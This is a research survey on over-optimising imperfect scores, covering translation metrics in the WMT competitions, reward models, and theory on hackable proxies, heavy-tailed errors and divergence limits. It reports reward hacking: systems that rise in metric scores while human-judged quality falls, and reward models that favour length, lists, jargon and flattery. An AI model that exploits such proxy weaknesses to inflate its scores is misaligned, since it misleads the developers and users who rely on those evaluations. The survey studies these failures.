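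Checking the result with a second model does not necessarily help. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) examines policies that researchers choose and evaluate with fitted models. It concludes that spurious gains can occur despite accuracy, stability and calibration, and even when the evaluation model is fitted to separate data. COMET-22 failed as a check in practice when its score rose during a run that ended with output in the wrong language.

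Even a metric that ranks every text correctly can rank systems wrongly. Suppose three texts have qualities of 1, 2 and 3, and a metric scores them 1, 2.1 and 3. One system always produces the middle text. Another produces the worst text 48 per cent of the time and the best one 52 per cent of the time. The second system has the higher average quality, 2.04 against 2, but the metric gives the first a higher average score, 2.1 against 2.04.

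*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the general theorem, which Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022. They call a score hackable if it ranks some pair of systems in the opposite order from true quality. If a system can shift its probabilities slightly in any direction, the only unhackable scores are those that rank all systems exactly as quality does and those that rank them all equal. This is because average score and average quality are both weighted sums over texts, and unless the weights match, some shift in probabilities raises one sum and lowers the other.

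According to a second theorem, which the paper corrects, a useful score that is not hackable exists in nearly all cases when the list of systems is finite. This is somewhat reassuring for a competition with 20 entries, but the theorem does not identify the score. Calling a score "hackable" is also a weak criticism, because the two systems it misranks may differ only trivially and training may never reach them. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained simple agents on imperfect rewards in small artificial environments. True reward rose and then fell in only 19.3 per cent of their experiments, so a flawed target often does no visible damage.

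### Heavy-tailed errors

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. They are much more common when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

Suppose a text scores 10, and its score is its quality plus an error. If quality and error are both standard normal, a quality of 5 with an error of 5 is e²⁵, or about 72 billion, times as likely as a quality of 0 with an error of 10. A very high score is therefore good evidence of quality. If the errors are heavy-tailed instead, a very large error is the more likely explanation, and we learn almost nothing about quality from the score.

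*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results for errors that are independent of quality. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the average quality of texts scoring above a threshold falls back to the average for all texts as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than exponential and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises indefinitely with the threshold.

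Translation quality has an upper limit. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) consider a quality spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an exponentially distributed error. If the error averages 0.1, their formula gives a quality of about 0.90 for the selected texts, and stricter selection does not change it. For errors with heavier tails, they suggest a rule of thumb for the smallest share of candidates that a developer can safely select. That share is about half when the correlation between score and quality is 0.9, and 14 per cent when it is 0.99. Safely selecting the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995, far higher than any translation metric achieves.

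The least plausible assumption here is that error is independent of quality, since a metric is likely to make its worst errors on bad and unfamiliar texts. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They find that selection still raises quality when quality and error are jointly normal and quality varies more than error. But they also construct a case in which worse texts tend to have errors that raise their scores more, and selection drives quality to its minimum. Kwa and colleagues give an example without heavy tails in which errors average zero at every level of quality but are large only for mediocre texts, so mediocre texts get the highest scores.

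Such results about limits can mislead when the search is of realistic size. The overrated class in the earlier example has no heavy tail, because none of its texts scores above 8. A large enough search would find ordinary texts that outscore the class, but only about one ordinary text in 130 million does. A developer who tries 10,000 or a million candidates therefore gets the bad texts from the overrated class.

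Measurements of real scores have the same limitation. Kwa and colleagues used a reward model called Starling to score 16,000 texts from the language model Llama, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. But a sample of that size has only a 15 per cent chance of including a kind of text that occurs once in 100,000. They also searched directly for high-scoring texts and found only modest rewards, but they acknowledge that a better search might have found higher ones.

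### Data or design

None of these calculations depends on why a metric overrates a text. The table of outcomes would be the same whether the overrated class was missing from the training ratings or the metric's encoder gave its texts the same vectors as good translations. The theorems therefore show that agreement with people on ordinary translations is not enough to show that a metric is safe to optimise, but we can't use them to find the weakness in a particular metric or tell whether it comes from the data or the design.

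*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that the design of the evaluation is a cause. In its model, quality has more dimensions than the evaluation covers, so an optimised system neglects whatever is unmeasured. Economists have long made this argument about employees whose pay depends on only part of their work. The argument fits MetricX-24's failure to account for the target language well, but it fits COMET's weakness with numbers less well because COMET's input included the digits.

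### Limits on the search

A developer who cannot remove a metric's errors can limit the pressure instead. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves both that a capable enough agent does great harm by maximising a loosely specified reward and that some such rewards are useful if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained. In practice, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a trusted system. If Q is the trusted system's distribution over texts and P the new system's, two measures of the distance are

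KL = Σ P × log(P/Q)

χ² = Σ (P − Q)² / Q

If the overrated class rises from one text in 10,000 to 1 per cent of the output, the KL penalty is 0.036 and the χ² penalty is 0.98. If it rises to 50 per cent, the KL penalty is 3.9 but the χ² penalty is about 2,500. The χ² penalty is much larger than the KL penalty when texts become many times more likely.

A limit on χ² restores a guarantee. For any metric with average squared error ε² on the trusted system's outputs,

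average size of the error on the new system's outputs ≤ √((1 + χ²) × ε²)

With ε = 0.1 and χ² no larger than 3, the average error cannot exceed 0.2, whatever weaknesses the metric has elsewhere. This bound needs no assumption about tails or independence. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proves a related lower limit on the improvement in true reward. Its penalty can be weaker when the score correlates more strongly with the true reward under the trusted system. The penalty beat the usual KL penalty in the paper's tests, which included traffic control and chatbot training.

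KL offers less protection when scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. Raising the probability of texts that score above 1,000 to 1 per cent adds at least 10 to the average score, with a KL divergence of 0.15. The same gain from texts that score above a million requires a divergence of only 0.0003. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average score can rise without limit in this way while the KL divergence approaches zero and quality does not improve. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that limits based on Rényi divergence, a family of measures closely related to χ², prevent this unbounded rise for a broad class of heavy tails.

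Any such limit also holds back good texts. The penalty depends only on how probable a text was before selection, so it treats a rare, excellent translation exactly like a rare, overrated one. With χ² capped at 3, either one can rise from 0.01 per cent of the output to at most about 1.7 per cent.

The limits also work better against gibberish than against fluent errors. An ordinary translation system is so unlikely to produce a jumble of five languages that even a KL penalty would penalize it heavily. But if one sample in ten has the wrong year, always choosing such a sample gives a divergence of only 2.3 in KL and 9 in χ². Always choosing from the best tenth of the translations gives the same values, so a limit strict enough to rule out the error would also rule out much of the benefit of selection.

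Setting the limit on selection requires information that developers often lack. Huang and colleagues designed a selection method that does not always choose the top-scoring text, which keeps the expected loss within a fixed bound however many samples are drawn. Its best setting depends on the metric's true error and on how often the system produces good texts. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to find the point at which more selection starts to reduce quality, but the method requires samples of the true reward, which in translation would mean new human ratings. Karwowski and colleagues avoid the need for these samples by assuming a known maximum difference between the score and the true reward. They stop training as soon as the true reward could begin to fall, given that maximum difference. This provably prevents the decline, but it lost between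 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average.

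## Metrics and human judgement in translation competitions and everyday use

Teams that enter WMT's yearly translation competition tune their systems to produce good translations and rank highly, not to find flaws in a metric. The organisers score all the entries automatically and have people judge many of the same translations. Comparing the two rankings shows how far ordinary tuning raises a metric's scores above the quality people see.

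### Tower in 2024

Unbabel, the company behind COMET, entered a 70-billion-parameter language model called Tower and chose its translations by MBR decoding with COMET. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) ranked Tower with AutoRank, which averages scores from a reference-based version of MetricX and the reference-free COMETKiwi. AutoRank puts the best system near 1 and the worst near the number of systems, and spaces the rest according to their metric scores. Tower got 1.0 in all 11 translation directions.

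People also rated Tower highly. They placed it in the top group of machine systems in 8 directions, compared with 9 for the most successful system, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Tower had the highest human score of any machine system outright only from English to Czech. From English to Spanish, annotators gave it 88.9 out of 100, behind four other systems. The best of those, Dubformer, got 93.4 from people but only 2.0 from AutoRank.

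The organisers think this happened because Tower's MBR decoding and their ranking both used COMET. That is probably right, but an AutoRank of 1.0 requires first or very nearly first place on both metrics, so Tower was also at or very near the top on MetricX, which a different company built from a different pre-trained model. Either Tower really was strong by MetricX's standards or the two metrics overrate some of the same translations.

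Charles University's CUNI-GA, another entry in the same competition, fell much further. Among the 15 machine systems that people judged from English to Czech, it had the fourth-best AutoRank but only the 12th-highest human score. "GA" presumably stands for genetic algorithm, the search method that Jon and Bojar had earlier used to raise metric scores.

### Hunyuan in 2025

For 2025 the organisers built AutoRank from five scores. They kept COMETKiwi, switched to a newer MetricX, and added xCOMET and two language models, GPT-4.1 and Command A, prompted to judge translations without a reference. They hoped metrics of different kinds would make up for each other's failures.

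The new AutoRank also had a clear winner. Shy-hunyuan-MT, built on a 7-billion-parameter Hunyuan model, came first in all 14 human-judged directions where AutoRank used learned metrics. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report that human judges scored it highest among the machine systems in only one of those directions, English to Korean. Its median human ranking among the machine systems was fourth. The table shows five directions, with human scores out of 100.

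| From English to | Hunyuan's human score | Its position among machine systems | Best machine system's human score | That system's AutoRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 87.1 | 2nd | 88.7 | 3.4 |
| Russian | 80.2 | 2nd | 83.4 | 4.4 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 4th | 77.6 | 1.8 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 7th | 85.8 | 2.5 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | joint 12th | 77.0 | 6.7 |

The team had trained the system by reinforcement learning, with a larger version of xCOMET and a prompted DeepSeek model as rewards. Three of AutoRank's five components, the smaller xCOMET and the two prompted judges, were therefore closely related to those rewards. The organisers saw similar drops from the automatic to the human ranking for other entries, at least some of which had used metrics in training or to choose among candidate translations.

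Fourth place is still impressive for such a small model. It was the best in 10 translation directions among systems with fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the tuning had not ruined it.

The Arabic result is a different kind of failure. The task required the Egyptian dialect, but systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic. The four judged systems with the best AutoRank all got human scores below 4. The organisers suspect that reference-free metrics miss this error because they usually receive no label for the target language. The error is a milder form of the wrong-language problem seen in training runs against COMETKiwi and MetricX, and a system can benefit from it without any tuning.

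Human scores can also be wrong. A researcher re-annotated 40 documents translated from English to Serbian because some official annotations had penalised correct passages or missed obvious errors. Hunyuan's score hardly changed, from 86.4 to 85.8, while GPT-4.1's fell from 93.8 to 82.8 and Claude's from 85.9 to 63.2. In the new annotations, Hunyuan scored above GPT-4.1 and had fewer errors than the human translation. One annotator and 40 documents are too few to settle the ranking, but some of the gap between AutoRank and human judgement may be noise in the human scores.

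### The same model with and without tuning

Hunyuan and Gemini differ in size, training data and much else, so their ranks are weak evidence of what the metric tuning did. The 2025 results include a better comparison. The organisers translated the test set with the language model Command A, using a plain prompt. Another entry, CommandA-WMT, used the same model after preference tuning and added MBR decoding and a reasoning step. A lower AutoRank is better.

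| Direction | AutoRank, plain | AutoRank, tuned | Human score, plain | Human score, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| English to Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| English to Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| Czech to German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

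AutoRank improved in every row. Human scores rose in four of the six, and slightly from English to Korean, where annotators used a different scale. Tuning usually helped, but less than AutoRank suggested. From Czech to German, the tuned version had the second-best AutoRank, ahead of Gemini and GPT-4.1, but human annotators ranked it eighth among the machine systems and significantly below the untuned version of the same model. In Arabic, the tuned version probably moved from the Egyptian dialect towards the standard language.

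The Polish company Laniqo provides a second comparison. *Laniqo at WMT25 General Translation Task* (Guttmann, Rostek and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that builds on EuroLLM-9B, a European language model, with preference tuning, retrieval of similar human translations, and decoding guided by quality scores. From English to Italian, Laniqo had a better AutoRank than plain EuroLLM-9B (7.6 against 15.2, where lower is better), but human annotators scored it significantly lower (53.4 against 56.6). The plain model was also at a disadvantage, because the organisers used a generic prompt instead of the one it was trained with.

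Tuning to a metric can also work as intended. One paper in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* introduces Direct Quality Optimization, which trains a multilingual translation model on preferences from a reference-free metric. Human evaluation confirmed the gains. The model also improved in languages it was not tuned on, which would be surprising if it had only learned tricks specific to the metric and a few languages.

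Unlike the hotel text and the hub texts, these results show that normal tuning was enough to put the wrong system first, even though nobody in the competitions was trying to break a metric. But competing systems differ in many ways at once. CommandA-WMT differs from Command A in training data, prompt and decoding method as well as in preference tuning, and no entry comes with a copy trained on a repaired metric. We therefore cannot tell from the rankings which weakness a system benefited from, let alone whether that weakness came from the metric's training data or its design.

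### One metric for tuning and judging

Metric interference is Pombal and colleagues' (2025) term for using the same metric, or a related one, both to tune a system and to evaluate it. When a system is selected for its high score, the metric tends to overrate it, and evaluating it with the same metric repeats those errors.

In the earlier example of ordinary noise, the score of the highest-scoring of 100 candidates overstated its quality by 1.77 on average. If a different metric then scores that text, and its errors have the same spread and a correlation of ρ with the first metric's, the expected overstatement is

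ρ × 1.77

If the two metrics' errors are unrelated, the second metric is unbiased. If the errors are correlated at ρ = 0.6, it still overstates quality by 1.06. Switching metrics therefore removes the interference only to the extent that the two metrics make different mistakes, and metrics that share an encoder or training ratings probably make many of the same mistakes.

The overlap between the metrics used to build systems and those used to rank them can begin before training. In 2025 the organisers published COMETKiwi scores for most of the recommended training data to help teams filter out bad sentence pairs, and AutoRank then used a larger COMETKiwi model. Of the 36 teams, 11 reported using MBR decoding and nine reported using reference-free metrics separately. Some teams had also used a prompted judge of the same kind as AutoRank's as a reward.

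Combining metrics reduces the problem for the same reason that changing them does. If a developer selects by the average of k metrics whose errors have variance 1 and correlation ρ with one another, the variance of the combined error is

(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

Averaging five metrics with unrelated errors cuts the error variance to 0.2, and the highest-scoring of 100 candidates then has an average quality of 2.29 instead of 1.77. If the metrics' errors are correlated at ρ = 0.6, the variance falls only to 0.68 and the average quality rises to 1.93. Rare texts that every metric overrates would remain a problem in either case.

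Combining metrics in MBR decoding also did better in the human ratings that Kovacs and colleagues collected, so the evidence for its benefit is not limited to automatic scores. Learned metrics disagree enough for a combination to be useful. In the 2025 data, the organisers sorted the systems' scores for each paragraph into ten equal groups, separately for each metric. For 24 per cent of the translated paragraphs, the most and least favourable metrics were at least six groups apart. But Hunyuan still came first under AutoRank, which also combined metrics. Combining metrics to select a translation reduces the influence of each metric's errors, but combining them to judge a system helps less if the system has already been trained on metrics related to most of them.

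### Metrics that decide which systems people judge

Human evaluation can correct a misleading metric score only if people judge the system's translations. In 2024 and 2025, WMT received too many entries for people to judge them all, so the organisers used the metric-based AutoRank to choose. The 2025 rule reserved the first eight places in each translation direction for the highest-ranked small, open systems, then filled the list to about 18 with the highest-ranked of the rest. Between 9 and 25 systems per direction were left out, and AutoRank became their official result.

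If AutoRank overrates a system at this stage, human evaluators can still mark it down, but if it underrates one, the system may never reach them and the error may go unnoticed. From English to Egyptian Arabic, plain Command A came second among machine systems in the human evaluation but only 15th of the 18 by AutoRank. A somewhat worse metric score might have excluded it from the human evaluation. Another 15 directions had no human evaluation.

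In August 2025, the organisers' *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warned that the automatic ranking might favour systems that use MBR decoding or reference-free metrics to choose their output. The paper said that the human ranking would replace the automatic one, but the human ranking could cover only the systems that the automatic ranking had selected.

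Selection also affects later metrics, because human judgements from the competition serve to test metrics and often to train them. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, analyse one way in which the choice of systems matters. Human error scores combine adequacy, meaning whether the translation keeps the source's meaning, with fluency. Across a set of systems, let σₐ² be the variance of the adequacy scores and σ_f² the variance of the fluency scores. The balance between them is

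β = σₐ² / (σₐ² + σ_f²)

If the variances are 9 and 1, β is 0.9. The human ranking then depends mostly on adequacy, and metrics sensitive to adequacy look best. With a different set of systems, β might be 0.5, and another metric might rank first even though no metric had changed.

*Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) reports that WMT's usual evaluation of metrics favours adequacy and ranks metrics that do the same higher. The comparison included a large COMETKiwi, which strongly favours adequacy, and a more balanced version of MetricX. If AutoRank determines which systems people judge, and those judgements determine which metrics are considered good enough for the next AutoRank, a bias could persist from year to year. Neither paper measures this whole loop, so its strength is unknown.

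The 2025 organisers also used a learned model to help choose the test texts. For news, speech and social media, they kept the documents that an improved source-only sentinel predicted would be hardest to translate. Perrella and colleagues had built the first such sentinel to expose a shortcut in metric rankings. Using one to find difficult texts makes sense, and the organisers checked the selected texts by hand, but the test still favours whatever the sentinel learned to score as difficult from its training ratings.

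For 2026 the organisers dropped automatic preselection. Kocmi (2026), in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, announced in March that people would evaluate all systems, though the plan allowed an exception for obviously bad outliers. To keep the cost down, WMT would show annotators several translations side by side and sample weaker systems less and less as the evaluation went on. The plan evidently went ahead, since the 2026 findings, which *Hy-MT3* cites, have the subtitle "Contrastive dynamic human evaluation at scale".

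This stops metrics from screening entries, but systems can still use automatic evaluation to choose their outputs. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry for all 23 translation directions that generates a series of candidate translations by repeated refinement. Language models then compare the candidates in pairs, and the candidate with the most wins becomes the output. On the 2025 test data, this clearly beat scoring each candidate separately and taking the highest. Direct comparison may avoid some problems with scoring scales, such as a judge giving nearly every candidate 95, but if the judges share a weakness, a candidate that benefits from it can still win.

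### Slang and literal translation on social media

People also use metrics every day on texts that differ greatly from those in the competitions. On Chinese social media, for example, a user may ask how many "mǐ" something cost, using a word that normally means "metre" as slang for money. xCOMET gave a score of 0.880 to a translation that asked how many metres the person had bought.

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations*, collected 1,444 such Chinese–English pairs for validation, with human scores from 0 to 3. In 29.36 per cent of them, xCOMET scored the translation above 0.7 although people gave it 0 or 1. The researchers had balanced the data so that each human score was equally common, so only about half of the translations were this bad, and xCOMET gave a high score to nearly 59 per cent of those. On a platform where one translation in ten is bad,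 the same failure rate would affect about 6 per cent of all translations.

The study's most striking claim is that metric scores rise as errors get worse. The full results are less dramatic.

| Worst error | Human score | COMETKiwi | xCOMET | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.326 | 0.532 | 0.568 | 0.573 |
| Minor | 1.818 | 0.611 | 0.765 | 0.622 |
| Moderate | 1.190 | 0.603 | 0.764 | 0.615 |
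| Severe | 0.287 | 0.569 | 0.743 | 0.622 |

All three metrics score severely flawed translations above error-free ones, but the whole increase comes between no error and a minor error. From minor to severe errors, COMETKiwi and xCOMET scores fall slightly, and BERTScore ends at the same value. xCOMET also has a very weak positive correlation with the human scores (0.055), which would be unlikely if it consistently scored worse translations higher. It would be more accurate to say that these metrics underrate good translations of slang and barely distinguish minor errors from severe ones.

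Qiu and colleagues offer a plausible reason. A literal translation of slang stays close to the source's wording but gets the meaning wrong, while a good one has to depart from that wording. A system selected for high xCOMET scores would thus tend to become more literal, even without producing any strange text.

They add that cultural errors make up 26 per cent of the whole dataset but 46.9 per cent of the bad translations that xCOMET scored highly. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the whole dataset includes good translations, which have few errors of any kind. If every cultural error fell in the bad half, the share there would be 52 per cent even if xCOMET treated all errors alike. A fairer test would compare the bad translations that xCOMET scored highly with those it scored low.

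The researchers blame the failure on metrics trained on general text to reward similarity. Missing cases in the human ratings could well explain xCOMET's result, since COMET judged biomedical text better after researchers added ratings from that field. But BERTScore, which uses no human ratings, did worst of the three, with a correlation of −0.115. Its problem must lie in the pre-trained model, the matching of similar words, or both.

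Prompted language models, which had no training on translation ratings, also did poorly. Qwen3-235B scored only 0.162 on Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect. When Qwen3-8B was given short notes explaining the slang, with no change to the model, the share of its scores that exactly matched the human scores rose from 31.60 to 44.35 per cent. This suggests that it lacked knowledge of the slang more than the ability to judge translations. However, when the researchers generated such notes for training, they showed the human score to the model that wrote them. If they produced the test notes the same way, the notes could have revealed part of the answer.

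Training on social media ratings also helped. Qiu and colleagues used 13,128 rated examples to train Qwen3-8B as a judge. Reinforcement learning on the ratings alone raised exact agreement from 31.60 to 41.55 per cent. Their full method, which also supplies the notes at first and gradually withdraws them, raised it to 45.22. Nearly three quarters of the gain came from ordinary training on relevant examples. This supports the view that missing data matter for a prompted judge, but it does not show the same for xCOMET. Retraining xCOMET on the same examples would test this directly. If it then scored translations of the slang correctly, its design could largely be ruled out as the cause. If it still scored literal translations higher, the likelier cause would be its encoder or the way it compares texts.

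The researchers also trained a translation model with their new judge as the reward. The share of low-quality translations on one test set fell from 25.6 to 4.9 per cent according to the language model GLM-5, and from 30.6 to 7.4 per cent according to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither model had supplied the reward, so their ratings are a better check than the judge's own. However, judged against human ratings on the validation set, GLM-5 sorted only 67 per cent of the translations correctly into good and bad, and Gemini 72 per cent, compared with about half for guessing.

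## Reward models, speech scores and image scores

Scorers built for other purposes can help show whether the weaknesses of translation metrics come from something specific to translation, such as how WMT collects ratings. Reward models are the most useful for this, because developers routinely train language models against them and researchers have changed both their training data and the language models they are built on. Researchers also have good demonstrations that speech and image scores can be gamed, but they have run fewer experiments on the causes.

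### Training on preference pairs

A reward model scores a chatbot's responses. To train one, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, and people or another model choose the better response in each pair. The developers then take a language model and give it an output layer that returns one number, r(x, y), for a response y to a prompt x. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two such rewards into the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂:

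P(y₁ over y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 1 gives 0.73. Training minimises

loss = −average of log P(chosen over rejected)

Reward models follow the regression paradigm except in their loss, which depends only on the difference between the rewards for two responses to the same prompt. Because the prompt is shared, a reward model cannot reduce its loss by recognising difficult prompts, as the source-only sentinels did with translation ratings. It can still do so by rewarding anything that is more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones, such as length.

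Gehrmann argues that metrics researchers and reward model researchers are studying the same subject separately. He analysed the citations in up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025, and found that fewer than 10 per cent were to papers in the other field. In his view, both fields keep running into the same problems, such as spurious correlations, and give the same methods different names.

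As an example, he ran COMETKiwi on difficult translation pairs from a benchmark for reward models. The benchmark's developers had called for more sophisticated methods but had not tested any translation metric. COMETKiwi was three years old and had only 550 million parameters, yet it picked the translation that people preferred in 86 per cent of the English-to-Chinese pairs, against 80 per cent for GPT-4o. It did much worse on translations into English, where it scored 59 per cent on the pairs from Chinese, against 77 per cent for GPT-4o. The example therefore shows that the benchmark left out a relevant comparison more than it shows that COMETKiwi is a better scorer.

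Gehrmann does not want the two fields to merge. A reward model has to cover many tasks and reflect one organisation's policies, and a score that has become a training target is no longer an independent check.

### Over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurements of what happens when a system is trained too hard against a reward model. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels. They then optimised against a proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

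The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting system, the gold score followed

best of n samples: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α describes the initial gain and β how fast it erodes. Suppose, for example, that α is 1 and β is 0.2. Choosing the best of n samples then works best at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples, and the whole gain disappears only at about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because each step starts from the system that the previous step produced.

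Ordinary noise could not have caused the decline, so the proxies' errors must have been worse than noise. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. Using four times as many comparisons brought an improvement, but going through the same comparisons four times did not, so the benefit came from the new data rather than longer training. Larger proxies also did better on the same data.

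Later experiments found the same rise and fall with other kinds of reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when GPT-4's judgements replaced the gold score. Correcting the training objective for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

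*Rubric Dropout* (2026) studies rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of specific criteria for a good answer. In a training run on medical questions, the gold score on a different medical benchmark peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240, then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72 per cent. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. Spelling out the criteria did not prevent over-optimisation, at least on questions unlike those used in training.

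Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If people's true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, they prove that

gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant. The best of n draws from a normal distribution lies at most √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, and nothing is known about responses that nobody compared.

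To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and raised M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then chose the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score grew in line with √(log M), which explained 99.2 per cent of the variation for the smallest proxy. Plain log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the two formulas fitted that proxy almost equally well. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fitted significantly better. Under either formula, the gold score rises very slowly as comparisons are added. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40 per cent.

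The limit holds however the proxy is trained, but a system may fall short of it. To prove that a system can come close, the researchers use an ideal proxy that treats every response without comparisons as average, so an unfamiliar text cannot get a high score. A real reward model generalises to unfamiliar texts and may score some of them far too high. The formula therefore describes how much a developer can gain from limited data, while the harmful errors depend on which comparisons the data contain and how the model generalises from them.

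### Length

Language models tend to write longer responses after training against a reward model. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied this in *A Long Way to Go*, using three datasets: WebGPT, with human judgements of answers to general questions; Stack, with technical answers ranked by users' votes; and RLCD, with conversations and preferences generated by a language model. On WebGPT, average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared only responses of similar length, 2 per cent of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, compared with 27 per cent on RLCD and 53 per cent on Stack.

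They also replaced the reward model with a simple formula that rewarded responses for being close to a target length. Simulated annotators preferred the resulting system to the original about as often as they preferred a system trained on the real reward model (56 against 58 per cent on WebGPT, and 64 against 63 per cent on RLCD). These annotators were language models and may favour length, so the result does not prove that people would be equally satisfied.

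To find the cause, Singhal and colleagues trained new reward models on pairs balanced so that the chosen response was longer about as often as it was shorter, and by similar amounts.

| Dataset | Correlation of reward with length, original pairs | Balanced pairs | Accuracy on preferences, original pairs | Balanced pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 | −0.13 | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| Stack | 0.55 | −0.09 | 70.0% | 61.9% |
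| RLCD | 0.67 | 0.62 | 80.0% | 73.1% |

On WebGPT and Stack, balancing removed the correlation, which is strong evidence that the imbalance in the pairs had caused it. On WebGPT, it also removed most of the reward model's accuracy above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Either the model had learned little besides length, or balancing left too few useful pairs. The RLCD result needs another explanation. The chosen responses there may share another feature that correlates with length, or the preference for longer text may come from the underlying language model.

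### Bold type and lists

*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) is the most direct demonstration that preference pairs can create a bias. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues started with about 71,600 preference pairs, removed every pair that contained bold type or lists, and added a few pairs in which only the chosen response had the format. They tested each reward model on 200 pairs of responses that differed only in format. An unbiased model would score the formatted version higher half the time.

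| Biased pairs added | Formatted version scored higher, bold | Formatted version scored higher, lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

About 100 pairs, or 0.14 per cent, were enough to create a clear preference for lists. These pairs are unusually effective because the two responses differ only in format, so the reward model can reduce its loss on them only by rewarding format. Ordinary pairs differ in many ways, so they probably teach such a bias less efficiently.

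Zhang and colleagues then used the biased reward models to train a version of Llama 3. No translation study has carried out all three of their steps, which were to change the data, retrain the scorer and optimise a system against it. After training, the language model used bold type and lists more often, but this also happened with the reward model trained on the cleaned data. Llama 3 already used these formats often, and the reward model trained without them still favoured bold slightly, in 57.5 per cent of 200 test pairs. That is only just outside what chance would produce, but even a weak preference can increase the use of bold when training repeatedly selects for it.

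Removing some biases from a reward model can leave or worsen others. Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model called FsfairX and a version that other researchers had trained on data designed to remove several biases, but not format biases. The debiased version scored the response with a list higher in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 68.5 per cent for the original. Its preference for bold text was weaker, at 77.5 per cent compared with 95.5.

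### Flattery, jargon and vagueness

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied how closely the unintended biases in everyday preference data match those of the reward models trained on it. They looked at length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, which means flattering the user or agreeing too readily. They used a language model to rewrite responses, aiming to strengthen one feature at a time without changing the rest. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 such pairs. The researchers then measured how often a reward model disagreed with the majority, which they called miscalibration.

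Miscalibration averaged 39.4 per cent across four reward models and exceeded 50 per cent for jargon and vagueness. The strength of each feature correlated at +0.36 with the models' choices and at −0.12 with people's. The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's, but the correlations have opposite signs, so the models tended to reward what people mildly disliked.

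All four models were trained on the same preference pairs. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response used a list, it was the chosen one 65.5 per cent of the time, compared with 54.4 per cent for jargon. These imbalances match the direction of the models' preferences, but not the size of their errors. Lists had the larger imbalance but the lowest miscalibration, around 15 per cent, because the human judges liked lists too. Jargon was almost balanced in the data but had one of the highest miscalibration rates.

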